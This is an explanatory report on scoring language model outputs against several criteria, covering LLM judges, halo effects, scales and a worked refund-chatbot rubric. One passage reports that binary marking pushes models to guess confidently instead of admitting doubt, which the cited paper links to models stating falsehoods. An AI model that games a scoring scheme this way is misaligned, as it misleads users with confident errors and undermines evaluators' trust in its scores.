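# Pass marks for language model outputs scored on several criteria: politeness, factual accuracy and consistency

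## Why one right-or-wrong mark is not enough

A language model is a computer program that responds to text by producing text, such as a summary or a message to a customer. People who build or buy one test it by marking its outputs. Some outputs have one correct form, which a marker can check against an answer key, but many do not. A shop's chatbot can explain a refund in thousands of acceptable ways, and its explanation can be friendly but wrong, or correct but rude. Evaluators therefore score such outputs separately on several qualities, called criteria, and then decide how high the scores must be for an output to pass.

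### Marking against a key

Binary correctness marks an output 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In the simplest version, exact match, a program awards the point only if the output is identical to a single stored reference answer. This can mark correct answers wrong. In an undated explainer on his website, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of "Madison" and "The capital is Madison", which answer the same question correctly but are different strings. Exact match works for labels, identifiers and short answers in a standard form. For numbers, evaluators usually allow a small tolerance.

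Graders check code by running it. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, and a model has to supply the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that repairs are marked with unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. One set of tests checks that the repair solves the reported problem, and another checks that the rest of the software still works. The repair gets its point only if it passes both sets.

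A single right-or-wrong mark is enough for some very hard work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and marked only the final answers. Physicists often write an answer as a formula, and one formula can take many equivalent forms, so a plain comparison would mark some correct answers wrong. The team decided against having another language model compare the formulas, because that would have added a source of error. Instead, they put numerical values into the questions so that each answer came out as numbers that nobody could easily guess. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, got 49 of the 50 right.

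The answer key still needed corrections. The team first marked several correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. Two questions did not specify a convention, so the graders had to allow more than one. The only problem that no agent solved was also hard to convert into numbers.

### What the mark loses

The problem is worse with code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, or about one problem in six across the whole set. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but its later audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required details that the task description never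 mentioned, so working code failed. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so unfinished code passed.

Better tests would fix those faults, but code can pass a fair test and still be code that nobody wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review of 296 changes written by AI agents. The reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. The paper estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. They objected to changes that did not do their job, broke something else, or were poor code by the project's standards. Unit tests don't measure the last of these. The agents dated from mid-2024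 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the estimate of half is probably out of date.

METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 problems. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%. But OpenAI picked problems that models kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

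Binary marking also encourages models to guess, because developers tune them to score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by always guessing than by admitting doubt. The paper argues that this is a large part of why models continue to state falsehoods with confidence. A binary mark gives 0 to both a wrong refund deadline and an offer to have a colleague check, although the wrong deadline leaves the customer worse off.

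The tasks discussed so far have an answer key. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes open-ended tasks as often allowing several valid responses and lacking any objective ground truth. Raschka gives the example of summarising a technical report in three bullet points. One attempt is factually correct but omits the main limitation. Another covers every result but uses five bullets. A third is concise and well organised but gets a number wrong. Marking all three 0 doesn't show the developer what to fix, while marking all three 1 lets a false number reach readers.

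Researchers tried for years to adapt answer keys to outputs with no single right answer by counting the words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, works this way. It rewards copying, so a good paraphrase can score badly.

### Rubrics and judges

The alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that states what earns each score and any weights. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement. They want the criteria to be in plain language, clearly organised, independent of one another, and checkable by another marker, who should reach the same result.

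People can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so for large numbers of outputs evaluators usually use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output against the rubric. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, describes several ways of using one. In direct scoring, the judge scores a single output. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two. It can also compare an output with a reference answer and, unlike exact match, allow for differences in wording. Yan considers pairwise comparison more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone. But as Raschka points out, the better of two responses may still not be good enough to use, so a pass mark needs a score for each output on its own. That score is a model's prediction and can be wrong.

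A marker can grade an output holistically, giving one score to the whole, or analytically, giving each criterion its own score. Both terms come from the marking of student essays. The University of Chicago was using holistic scores for a writing examination by 1943, and the American Advanced Placement examinations adopted the method around 1956. Two readers, trained together on sample papers, each gave the essay a single mark for its overall quality, and a more experienced reader settled large disagreements. Analytic markers scored traits such as organisation and wording separately and added up the results.

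Some schemes fell between holistic scoring and scoring each criterion separately. A scoring guide from a 1969 study at the City University of New York had five criteria, ranging from ideas to punctuation, with three levels for each. Readers using a guide like this consider every criterion and then settle on one mark, so the grading is still holistic. Grading is also holistic when a judge is told to consider politeness, accuracy and consistency and then give one number from 1 to 10.

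Teachers have argued for decades over holistic and analytic marking, and most of their arguments also apply to language model outputs. The most common complaint about holistic marks is that nobody can tell from a 3 on a 4-point scale what to improve. Analytic marking has critics too. A group of college writing teachers named 124 criteria they used, so a list of five or six must leave a good deal out. Separate scores can also be less independent than they look, because a rater's impression on one criterion tends to influence the scores on the others (the halo effect).

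Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that scores each criterion separately by default and sends each one to the judge in its own request, to limit halo effects, in which the score on one criterion influences the others. They add that separate scores let an evaluator measure how reliable the judge is on each criterion and let a developer see which fault to work on.

Some rubrics do use binary marks for individual criteria. Chen and colleagues call a rubric atomic when every criterion is a small yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply states the return deadline. Rao and Callison-Burch describe such criteria as thresholded decisions. The term fits because whoever wrote the question has already decided how much is enough, and the judge only reports whether the output meets that threshold.

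### How multi-criteria scoring began, 2022 to 2023

What follows is history. The models in these studies are long obsolete, but later rubrics build on the same methods.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. They used seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measure. "Holistic" in the title means broad, almost the opposite of its meaning in essay marking. HELM profiles whole models, so it does not show whether a particular reply is acceptable.

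Work in 2023 applied separate criteria to individual outputs. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave a judge the definition of one criterion, such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. The judge tended to repeat the same whole number, often a 3, which left outputs tied. To separate them, *G-EVAL* multiplied each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it and added up the results. For example, a judge that assigns 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 4 gives a score of 3.4.

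G-Eval compared its scores with human ratings of news summaries by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation averaged 0.514 over four criteria, compared with 0.165 to 0.205 for the ROUGE measures, which count overlapping words. Without weighting each possible score by its probability, the average was still 0.502, so almost all of the gain over ROUGE came from using a model as judge.

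That comparison does not show whether splitting quality into criteria helps, but *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly. It defined 12 skills, including factuality, completeness and conciseness, and used a model to pick the three that mattered most for each instruction. Human raters and model judges then scored each chosen skill from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 instructions, GPT-4's correlation with the human raters rose from 0.641 with one overall score to 0.680 with skill-by-skill scores. The correlation rose more for the weaker judges, from 0.360 to 0.424 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.352 to 0.432 for Claude.

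These improvements are real but fairly small. Removing the reference answer had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4's figure from 0.680 to 0.516. On this evidence, the stronger argument for analytic grading is that an evaluator can use the separate scores, rather than that it modestly increases agreement with people.

Chen and colleagues recount that developers have since extended rubrics from testing to training, where the scores serve as a reward signal. But a judge can rank outputs much as people do without establishing how high a score has to be to pass.

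### Where a threshold can sit

A threshold turns a score into a decision. It can apply to one criterion, one output or the whole system, and this report uses a different name for each.

A cut-off is the lowest acceptable score on a single criterion. A shop that will not tolerate wrong information about refunds might set a cut-off for accuracy and reject any reply that scores below it, however polite the reply is.

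A pass mark is the lowest combined score at which an output passes. Computing that score requires a rule for combining the criteria, and the same output can pass under one rule and fail under another.

A release bar is the share of outputs that must pass before the whole system is accepted. A bar below 100% allows a system that will sometimes send unacceptable replies, however bad those replies are.

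The maintainers' reviews show how much the pass rate depends on where the line for a single output is set. Besides accepting or rejecting each change, the maintainers rated its progress towards being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. METR then repeated its analysis, counting a change as a pass if it scored above 80%. That line works as a pass mark, although the maintainers gave the overall rating directly instead of computing it from separate criteria. About 85% of the human-written changes got to 80% or more, while the same maintainers accepted only 68% outright, a difference of about 17 percentage points.

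Pass rates of this sort describe a system, but they do not set the standard for releasing it. GPT-6-Astra scored 98% on the physics problems, but whether that is good enough can be judged only once someone states what share is required. OpenAI uses benchmark results to inform its deployment decisions, so a faulty test of individual outputs can distort a decision about the whole system.

### Four replies from a refund assistant

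In this invented example, a shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds. An evaluator has scored four of its replies on three criteria, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Reply | Politeness | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friendly, wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2. Curt, right | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3. Sound throughout | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 4. Right this time, unstable | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

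The politeness score is the average of several ratings of the reply. The evaluator rescales this average so that the lowest possible rating becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Accuracy is the share of 20 checklist points that a reply meets. Reply 1 meets 12 of them, reply 3 meets 17, and replies 2 and 4 meet 19 each. A right-or-wrong mark that required all 20 would be 0 for every reply in the table.

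To measure consistency, the evaluator asks the assistant the customer's question again in ten different wordings and counts how many answers agree with the original reply. Reply 4 has almost no faults on the checklist, but six of the ten answers disagreed with it. Reply 1 was wrong, although nine of the ten answers agreed with it.

The three columns share a scale, but accuracy and consistency are based on counts, while politeness is an average of opinions. One checklist point changes accuracy by 0.05, and one disagreeing answer changes consistency by 0.10. A politeness score of 0.90 doesn't correspond to a number of points or answers.

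## Writing the criteria and choosing a scale for each

Before marking any replies, an evaluator words each criterion and chooses a scale for it. If the wording is loose, one fault can lower several scores. If the scale is poor, good and bad replies can get the same score, or one reply can get a different score each time the judge reads it.

### Wording that keeps criteria apart

If the refund rubric asked for "correct information" under accuracy and "a reliable answer" under consistency, an answer with the wrong return deadline could lose points under both, and the combined score would count one mistake twice. The usual remedy is to state in each criterion which errors the others cover.

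*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) prints the wording of the 66 criteria in POLLUX, a benchmark for models that write Russian. The coherence criterion covers whether the parts of a text follow from one another and whether the text contradicts itself. Under an attached note, raters must not lower the coherence score for a factual error that leaves the logic intact, because factual accuracy has its own criterion. An article that misdates a battle and then reasons soundly from the wrong date loses points for accuracy only. If the wrong date also makes the article contradict itself, it loses points for both, which is fair because it has two faults.

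POLLUX's literacy criterion works the same way. It covers spelling, punctuation and grammar, but not speech errors, which have a separate criterion. If the user asked for text in the style of a five-year-old, raters choose "not applicable" instead of deducting points.

The team also looked for overlaps before settling on its list. Five authors voted on whether the two criteria in each of the 231 pairs among 22 general criteria were correlated. They merged the pairs that at least three of them considered correlated, 13.8% of the total, which left 13 criteria. When raters later scored real outputs, the correlations between criteria were very low, with none above 0.13. The scale may partly explain this, since most criteria have only three possible scores and the average output scores around 1.5 out of 2, which leaves little room for scores to move together.

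*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, turns the same idea into two rules. The first is that each criterion tests exactly one thing, so a response can't be both right and wrong under it. The second is that the criteria don't overlap and together cover the whole correct answer. Full coverage suits questions that have a correct answer. Nobody can list everything that makes a reply polite, so a politeness rubric can cover only the parts that matter most.

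A criterion can easily break the one-thing rule by accident. *AGACCI* (2025), a system for grading students' programming work, scores the coherence of a comment from 1 to 5, and a 5 requires both logical flow and "profound substance". A two-sentence comment therefore can't get full marks for coherence, even if its second sentence follows perfectly from its first. The system's scale for logical consistency also requires well-developed arguments, so the same thin comment loses points there too. A developer who sees a 2 for coherence can't tell whether to reorder the text or add to it.

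Each criterion should also make sense by itself. *Rubricon* (2026) rejects the criterion "Includes a valid experimental approach not listed above", because "above" no longer makes sense if someone reorders the list. Its rules also require every criterion to spell out abbreviations and give the full name of any research paper it refers to, even if the previous criterion already does. In the refund rubric, "States the deadline" should become "States how many days after delivery the customer can return the item". Repeating these details helps because many evaluators send the judge one criterion at a time, without the rest of the list.

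### Halo and how to measure it

Even when the criteria are carefully worded, a judge may let a reply's quality on one criterion influence its score on another, which is called the halo effect. Reply 1 from the refund assistant is friendly and meets 12 of its 20 accuracy points. If its friendly tone led a judge to credit two of the eight points it misses, its accuracy score would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. The halo effect therefore makes a reply's quality look more even across the criteria than it is.

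Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that language models confuse criteria when they score texts, in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They took 1,000 texts and damaged one quality at a time, in 18 ways. For example, they swapped sentences to spoil coherence and misspelt words to spoil grammar. The score for the damaged quality should drop and unrelated scores should stay the same, but the judges confused the criteria, including GPT-4, the strongest one tested. Those models are long out of date, but the method can still be used to test a new judge.

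Correlating a judge's scores on different criteria takes less work, but a high correlation doesn't establish halo, because real qualities often go together. A student who argues well usually also writes grammatically, so even a perfect judge would give that student high marks for both. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found raw correlations between criteria of 0.48 to 0.79 for model judges on a set of student essays, and 0.64 for human scores on the same essays. These figures don't separate the effect of halo from that of students being good at several things.

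Sunkavalli therefore measured halo from residuals. A statistical model estimates how good each essay is, how harsh each judge is and how hard each criterion is. It then predicts every score from these estimates, and the residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Without halo, a judge's residuals for grammar should not correlate with its residuals for argument. They correlate if essays that score higher than predicted for grammar also tend to score higher than predicted for argument. The halo figure is the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria.

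Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five criteria. Their mean residual halo was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had a residual halo between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. The judges' mean exceeded the average of the human figures by slightly more than the margin set in advance.

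But in that comparison, the judges read Portuguese essays while the human raters read English ones, and the two groups used different criteria. When Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and included both groups in one statistical model, the result reversed.

| English essay set | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | The two human raters |
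|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the original comparison but leaves the question open, partly because the check came after the first result was known. Simply adding the judges to the model raised the human raters' figures from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, so a halo of 0.264 can't be compared with a figure from another study. The audit gives good reason to think that judges have halo, but not that they have more of it than trained people.

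Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measure the problem without predicting scores. For example, to test how a judge scores the relevance of news summaries, they take summaries that people gave the same relevance score and split them into two halves, one where the human scores for other qualities, such as fluency, are close to the relevance score and one where they are far from it. They repeat this for every relevance score and pool the matching halves into two groups. If the judge's scores depend only on relevance, they should correlate with human relevance scores about equally well in both groups. If they also depend on fluency, the correlation will be lower in the group where human scores for fluency and relevance are far apart. Li and Chaturvedi call the difference between the two correlations CorrGap.

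Ten models scored summaries, conversations and stories, using three prompting methods. Every combination of model and prompting method had a significant gap on at least one criterion. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall results. Its average gap was 0.20 on news summaries, with significant gaps on all four criteria, and 0.09 on conversations, with a significant gap on one of four. Larger models agreed better with people but did not reliably have smaller gaps. The human raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, so the gap is less likely to come from halo in the human scores.

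One method, FactScore, had a small gap of 0.05 to 0.06, which was not significant. A general judge scoring the same quality had a gap of 0.12 to 0.22. FactScore breaks a summary into single claims and checks each one against the source article, and fluency has little chance to affect a judgment of whether one small claim is true. This supports scoring the refund assistant's accuracy against 20 separate points.

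Telling the judge to ignore the other criteria barely helped. The average gap went from 0.183 to 0.186 for one model, 0.161 to 0.163 for another and 0.164 to 0.161 for a third. Li and Chaturvedi did not test notes like those in POLLUX, which are more specific because they name the fault to ignore. Such notes are still worth writing because they settle what a score means, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model judge will follow them.

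Li and Chaturvedi got better results by editing the judge's reasoning. In their method, DimCheck, the judge first explains its view of the text. A model then takes each of the other criteria in turn and deletes remarks that belong only to it, and the judge scores again from what is left. This lowered the three average gaps to 0.164, 0.142 and 0.139 and left agreement with people about the same. The gain is modest, and each score requires several extra model calls.

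### One call per criterion, or one for the whole rubric

A more common precaution is to send each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that its score on one criterion can't influence its score on the next. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software does this by default. When Sunkavalli tried it with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

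Li and Chaturvedi found less of a pattern. Moving from separate requests to a joint one widened the average gap from 0.164 to 0.205 for Qwen3-32B, hardly changed it for Llama 3.3 70B, and narrowed it slightly for Gemma 3 27B. Separate requests have a limited effect because the judge still reads the whole text each time, including any friendly wording when it is scoring only accuracy.

Judging each criterion in a separate request costs more, but the cost rises much less than the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three judges score the same material, from student essays to chatbot replies, both one criterion at a time and with whole rubrics. Judging one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests per judge, 4.9 times the 1,021 needed for whole rubrics. The cost was only 1.82 times as high for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini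 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure depends partly on which companies happened to serve the requests, and at list prices it would have been 1.56. Rao and Callison-Burch think the increase is small mainly because the judge has to reason about every criterion and explain its verdict either way, and that output makes up much of the bill.

The more expensive method did not produce more accurate scores. The study made 27 comparisons of the two methods, testing each of the three judges on nine sets of human-rated material. In 16 comparisons, a statistical test found that the methods' accuracy differed by less than five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. Whole-rubric judging was significantly more accurate in two, by about six points, when Luna and Gemini judged learners' essays. It was significantly less accurate in another two, by 5.3 and 4.5 points,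 though those losses are less certain after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The two methods still often disagreed on individual scores. Between them, 24.3% of Luna's verdicts differed. On a sample of the material, 13.8% also differed when Luna received the same whole-rubric request twice, so much of the disagreement between the methods is ordinary inconsistency.

These studies' results are compatible because they measured different things. Halo can distort the pattern of scores across criteria while leaving the share of correct scores roughly unchanged. If only the total matters, one request for the whole rubric is cheaper and probably as good. If the evaluator will set a cut-off for accuracy alone, or a developer will use the separate scores to decide what to fix, separate requests are worth paying for, at less than double the price.

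### Choosing between yes/no, ordinal and continuous scores

A yes/no criterion records whether a reply reaches a standard. An ordinal criterion has a few ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, and records roughly how good the reply is. A continuous one allows any value in a range, such as 0 to 100. Finer scales can record more, but only if the judge can tell the extra levels apart.

Autorubric accepts yes/no criteria, ordinal criteria and unordered categories such as "too short", "about right" and "too long" in the same rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately left out continuous scores. Instead, the writer of the rubric assigns a number to each option. Martynov and colleagues gave most of POLLUX's criteria the scores 0, 1 and 2, because people readily understand these as inadequate, acceptable and excellent. They expected the number of criteria to capture fine differences between outputs, so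 each criterion could be coarse. They used yes/no for a few serious violations.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of scales. The study used 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six models scored every item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The team then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

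They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when the scores are identical. The ICC drops if every model score is a point too low, but an ordinary correlation can still be perfect because it measures only whether the scores rise and fall together. The ICC is therefore the better measure for anyone who plans to set a cut-off.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
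|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale ranked first, but its lead over 0 to 100 is small for a study of 150 items. The ranking also doesn't fit the simple explanation that coarser scales are easier to use, because 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10, so the study compares ranges of numbers more than numbers of levels. It did not include yes/no scoring.

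Agreement depended far more on what was being scored than on the scale. On a 0 to 5 scale, it was 0.905 for the similarity of two sentences, but only 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for open-ended answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots. MT-Bench was an exception to the main result, because its agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale, at 0.570. The judges included GPT-4o and other models that are now well behind, so the exact figures would probably be different with current models.

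A related result will probably hold for longer. Li and colleagues converted scores from the three scales to a range of 0 to 1 and checked whether each model's scores were equivalent across them. The scores nearly matched for moral choices, with an average ICC of 0.958, but agreed less on MT-Bench, where the average was 0.740. Changing the scale of a subjective criterion can therefore change which replies score well, so an evaluator who switches from 1–5 to 1–10 can't just double the old cut-off.

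### Crowded scores and changing scores

Judges often use only a small part of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, with one response in each pair known to be better. The judges saw each response alone and gave it a single overall rating. On a scale of 1 to 10, the better responses often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave even the worse responses averages between 7 and 8. Most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. When nearly every score is a 7, 8 or 9, few cut-offs can separate good responses from bad ones.

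Crowding also produces ties. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 70B rated the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, rated both the same in 42.5%, and put them in the wrong order in 7.4%. Moving to a 1-to-10 scale cut ties to 27.1% and raised correct orderings to 61.2%, but it also raised wrong orderings to 11.7%. The same pattern held for all 12 judges.

The ratings were unstable too. Each judge rated every response ten times, with the usual randomness in its output on. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. A reply near a cut-off could therefore pass on one rating and fail on the next.

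Scores don't always cluster near the top. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of judging methods used newer models and a separate criterion for each quality, and all three main judges gave lower scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded material. On the learners' essays, people had put 36.3% of scores at levels 4 and 5, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there, and their scores clustered lower on the scale. An evaluator should look at how a judge's scores are spread before setting any threshold. "Checking that the verdicts can be trusted" covers how to correct a judge that is too harsh or too generous.

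### Anchors, repeats and probabilities

The first way to reduce crowding is to write anchor descriptions, which state what a reply must be like to earn a particular score. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 100 on which about 60 means useful but noticeably limited. A score near 100 requires positive evidence that the response is close to ideal, not just the absence of an obvious error. This rule counters the habit of giving high marks to anything that looks all right.

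Anchors are easiest to apply when they describe something a rater can count. POLLUX's literacy criterion gives 2 for no errors, 1 for one error and 0 for two or more, so two raters who find the same errors must give the same score. But a long essay with two errors gets the same 0 as a two-line message with two. Hu and colleagues included a fluency scale with anchors that depend on judgement, such as "some obvious grammatical errors" for a 3 and "major grammatical errors" for a 2. Raters can adjust for the length of the text when they apply these anchors, but they can disagree about what counts as major.

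Anchors can also leave out things that human raters learned in training. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that this explains some of the low scores on the learners' essays, since the raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the judges' instructions. They formed this idea after seeing the errors and haven't tested it. Adding a sample reply for each level could test it.

Another way to steady a score is to ask for it several times and take the average. Sunkavalli calculated how much this helps with a standard formula:

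reliability = E / (E + R / k)

E is how much scores vary because the essays differ, R is how much they vary when the same judge repeats the same essay, and k is the number of repeats. With the averages across all 12 judges (13,716 for E and 1,877 for R), one rating has a reliability of 0.88 and five together have 0.97. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single rating, and the other three needed two.

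This looks far more stable than what Girrbach's team found, but the two studies used different tests. Girrbach's test counts any change from a 4 to a 5 as a disagreement. Sunkavalli's compares such changes with the differences between essays, which are large when some essays are very good and others very poor. A judge whose scores vary by a point may be good enough for ranking a mixed batch, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular reply reaches a cut-off.

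Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error. If a judge marks every essay 100 points too low, the average of 50 ratings will also be about 100 points too low. Sunkavalli could compare the judges with a second trained human on the English essays, and the best judge came closer than that human to the first human's scores on only one of the four sets.

If a judge's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can get a finer score from a single request. A token is a word or part of one, and a model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. The evaluator can average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, as G-Eval does.

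Suppose a judge model gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4, 30% of a 5 and 10% of a 3. The reply's score is the weighted average, 4.2. Another reply with the chances of a 5 and a 3 swapped scores 3.8. If the judge picked a single rating instead, both replies would most often get a 4. The weighted average is also the same every time, since it doesn't depend on which rating the judge happens to pick.

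Girrbach and colleagues found that this weighting usually did as well as ordinary 1-to-10 ratings at picking the better of two responses, and raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. But the method failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because Prometheus did not follow the required prompt. Some companies also don't release the probabilities, so Li and Chaturvedi could not use the method with GPT-5.4.

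### Several yes/no questions instead of one grade

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by splitting a quality scored on a scale into yes/no questions and counting the yes answers. The judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and a developer can see which questions a reply failed.

Rao and Callison-Burch's test of Autorubric doesn't settle whether a judge is more reliable on yes/no criteria than on ordinal ones. On 100 chatbot conversations written for the test, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38 to 58% of the time on four ordinal criteria, such as helpfulness. But two options are easier to guess than several, and factual accuracy may also be easier to judge than helpfulness. On the ordinal criteria, the judge was within one level of the reference 85 to 93% of the time. On a measure of agreement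 that allows for chance, naturalness, one of the ordinal criteria, scored higher than factual accuracy (0.719 compared with 0.642). The two figures use different versions of the measure, so they don't prove that the judge is more reliable on ordinal criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading the results as a ranking of criterion types.

Li and Chaturvedi made a fairer comparison because they scored the same qualities both ways. They tested CheckEval, which replaces each grade with a set of yes/no questions, with three judges. The questions reduced the influence of other criteria for all three judges on news summaries but increased it for all three on conversations. Agreement with human scores fell in five of the six cases, for example from 0.511 to 0.422 for Gemma 3 27B on conversations.

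Agreement is probably lower partly because a checklist gives credit only for what its writer thought of, while people who rate a conversation can react to anything in it. A count also treats every question as equally important unless the writer adds weights. Yes/no questions still leave the problem of where to draw the line, since a judge asked "Is the reply reasonably brief?" must decide what is reasonable.

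Asking a single yes/no question and using the probability of "yes" as a grade is a poor compromise. When Girrbach's team tried it, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they agreed less well with human grades than ordinary ratings did.

On this evidence, yes/no questions suit qualities made up of separate, checkable parts, such as the facts in a refund reply, while a graded scale suits qualities that people judge as a whole and by degree. Politeness has some parts that can be checked separately, but people also judge it as a whole and by degree.

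### One politeness criterion, written both ways

The graded version for the refund assistant could read as follows.

*How courteously does the reply treat the customer? Consider only its manner. Do not lower the score because the information is wrong, because the reply refuses a refund, or because it is short.*

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Courteous throughout, and shows concern for the customer's problem |
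| 4 | Courteous, with one cold or mechanical phrase |
| 3 | Neither courteous nor rude; gives the information and nothing more |
| 2 | Impatient or dismissive in at least one place |
| 1 | Insults, mocks or blames the customer |

The politeness scores in the refund table come from this version, with five ratings for each reply. Reply 2, the curt one, received four 3s and a 4, an average of 3.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is (3.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.55.

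The yes/no version asks five questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

1. Does the reply acknowledge the customer's problem?
2. Does the reply avoid blaming the customer?
3. Is the reply free of insults?
4. Does the reply ask the customer to do things, instead of ordering them to?
5. Does the reply offer further help?

Reply 2 fails the questions about acknowledgement and further help but passes the other three, so it scores 0.60, close to its graded score. The two versions differ more on worse replies. A reply that calls the customer an idiot but does everything else on the list passes four of the five questions and scores 0.80, the same as reply 3's politeness score in the table. On the graded version it gets a 1, which converts to 0.

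## Scoring politeness

Politeness is how considerate a reply's wording is towards the reader. A polite reply to a refund request doesn't insult the customer, blame them or order them about, and it softens bad news. The same words can be polite in one conversation and sarcastic in another, so whoever scores a reply also needs to see the message it answers.

### What politeness leaves out

Several other qualities often accompany politeness, and a loosely worded criterion will pick them up as well.

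| Quality | What it concerns | How it can differ from politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendliness | "Hi there! Forgot the receipt again, silly?" is warm but blames the customer |
| Empathy | Recognising the customer's feelings | "Please allow five working days" is polite but shows no empathy |
| Formality | Choice of register | "You have failed to supply a receipt" is formal but accusing |
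| Flattery | Praise for the customer | "What a brilliant question!" adds praise that courtesy doesn't require |
| Agreement | Accepting what the customer says | "I'm sorry, but the deadline has passed" is polite and disagrees |

Researchers can vary politeness, formality and empathy separately. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) rewrote transcripts of conversations between customers and contact-centre staff. They raised politeness by changing phrases like "Can you" to "Could you please", formality by changing "Hello" to "Greetings", and empathy by changing "I see" to "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that".

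Agreement matters most when the customer is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who disagree with them, recorded whether the model apologised separately from whether it kept its claim. The refund assistant's politeness scale makes the same separation, by telling raters not to mark a reply down for refusing a refund. (Whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate is a question for "When raising one score lowers another".)

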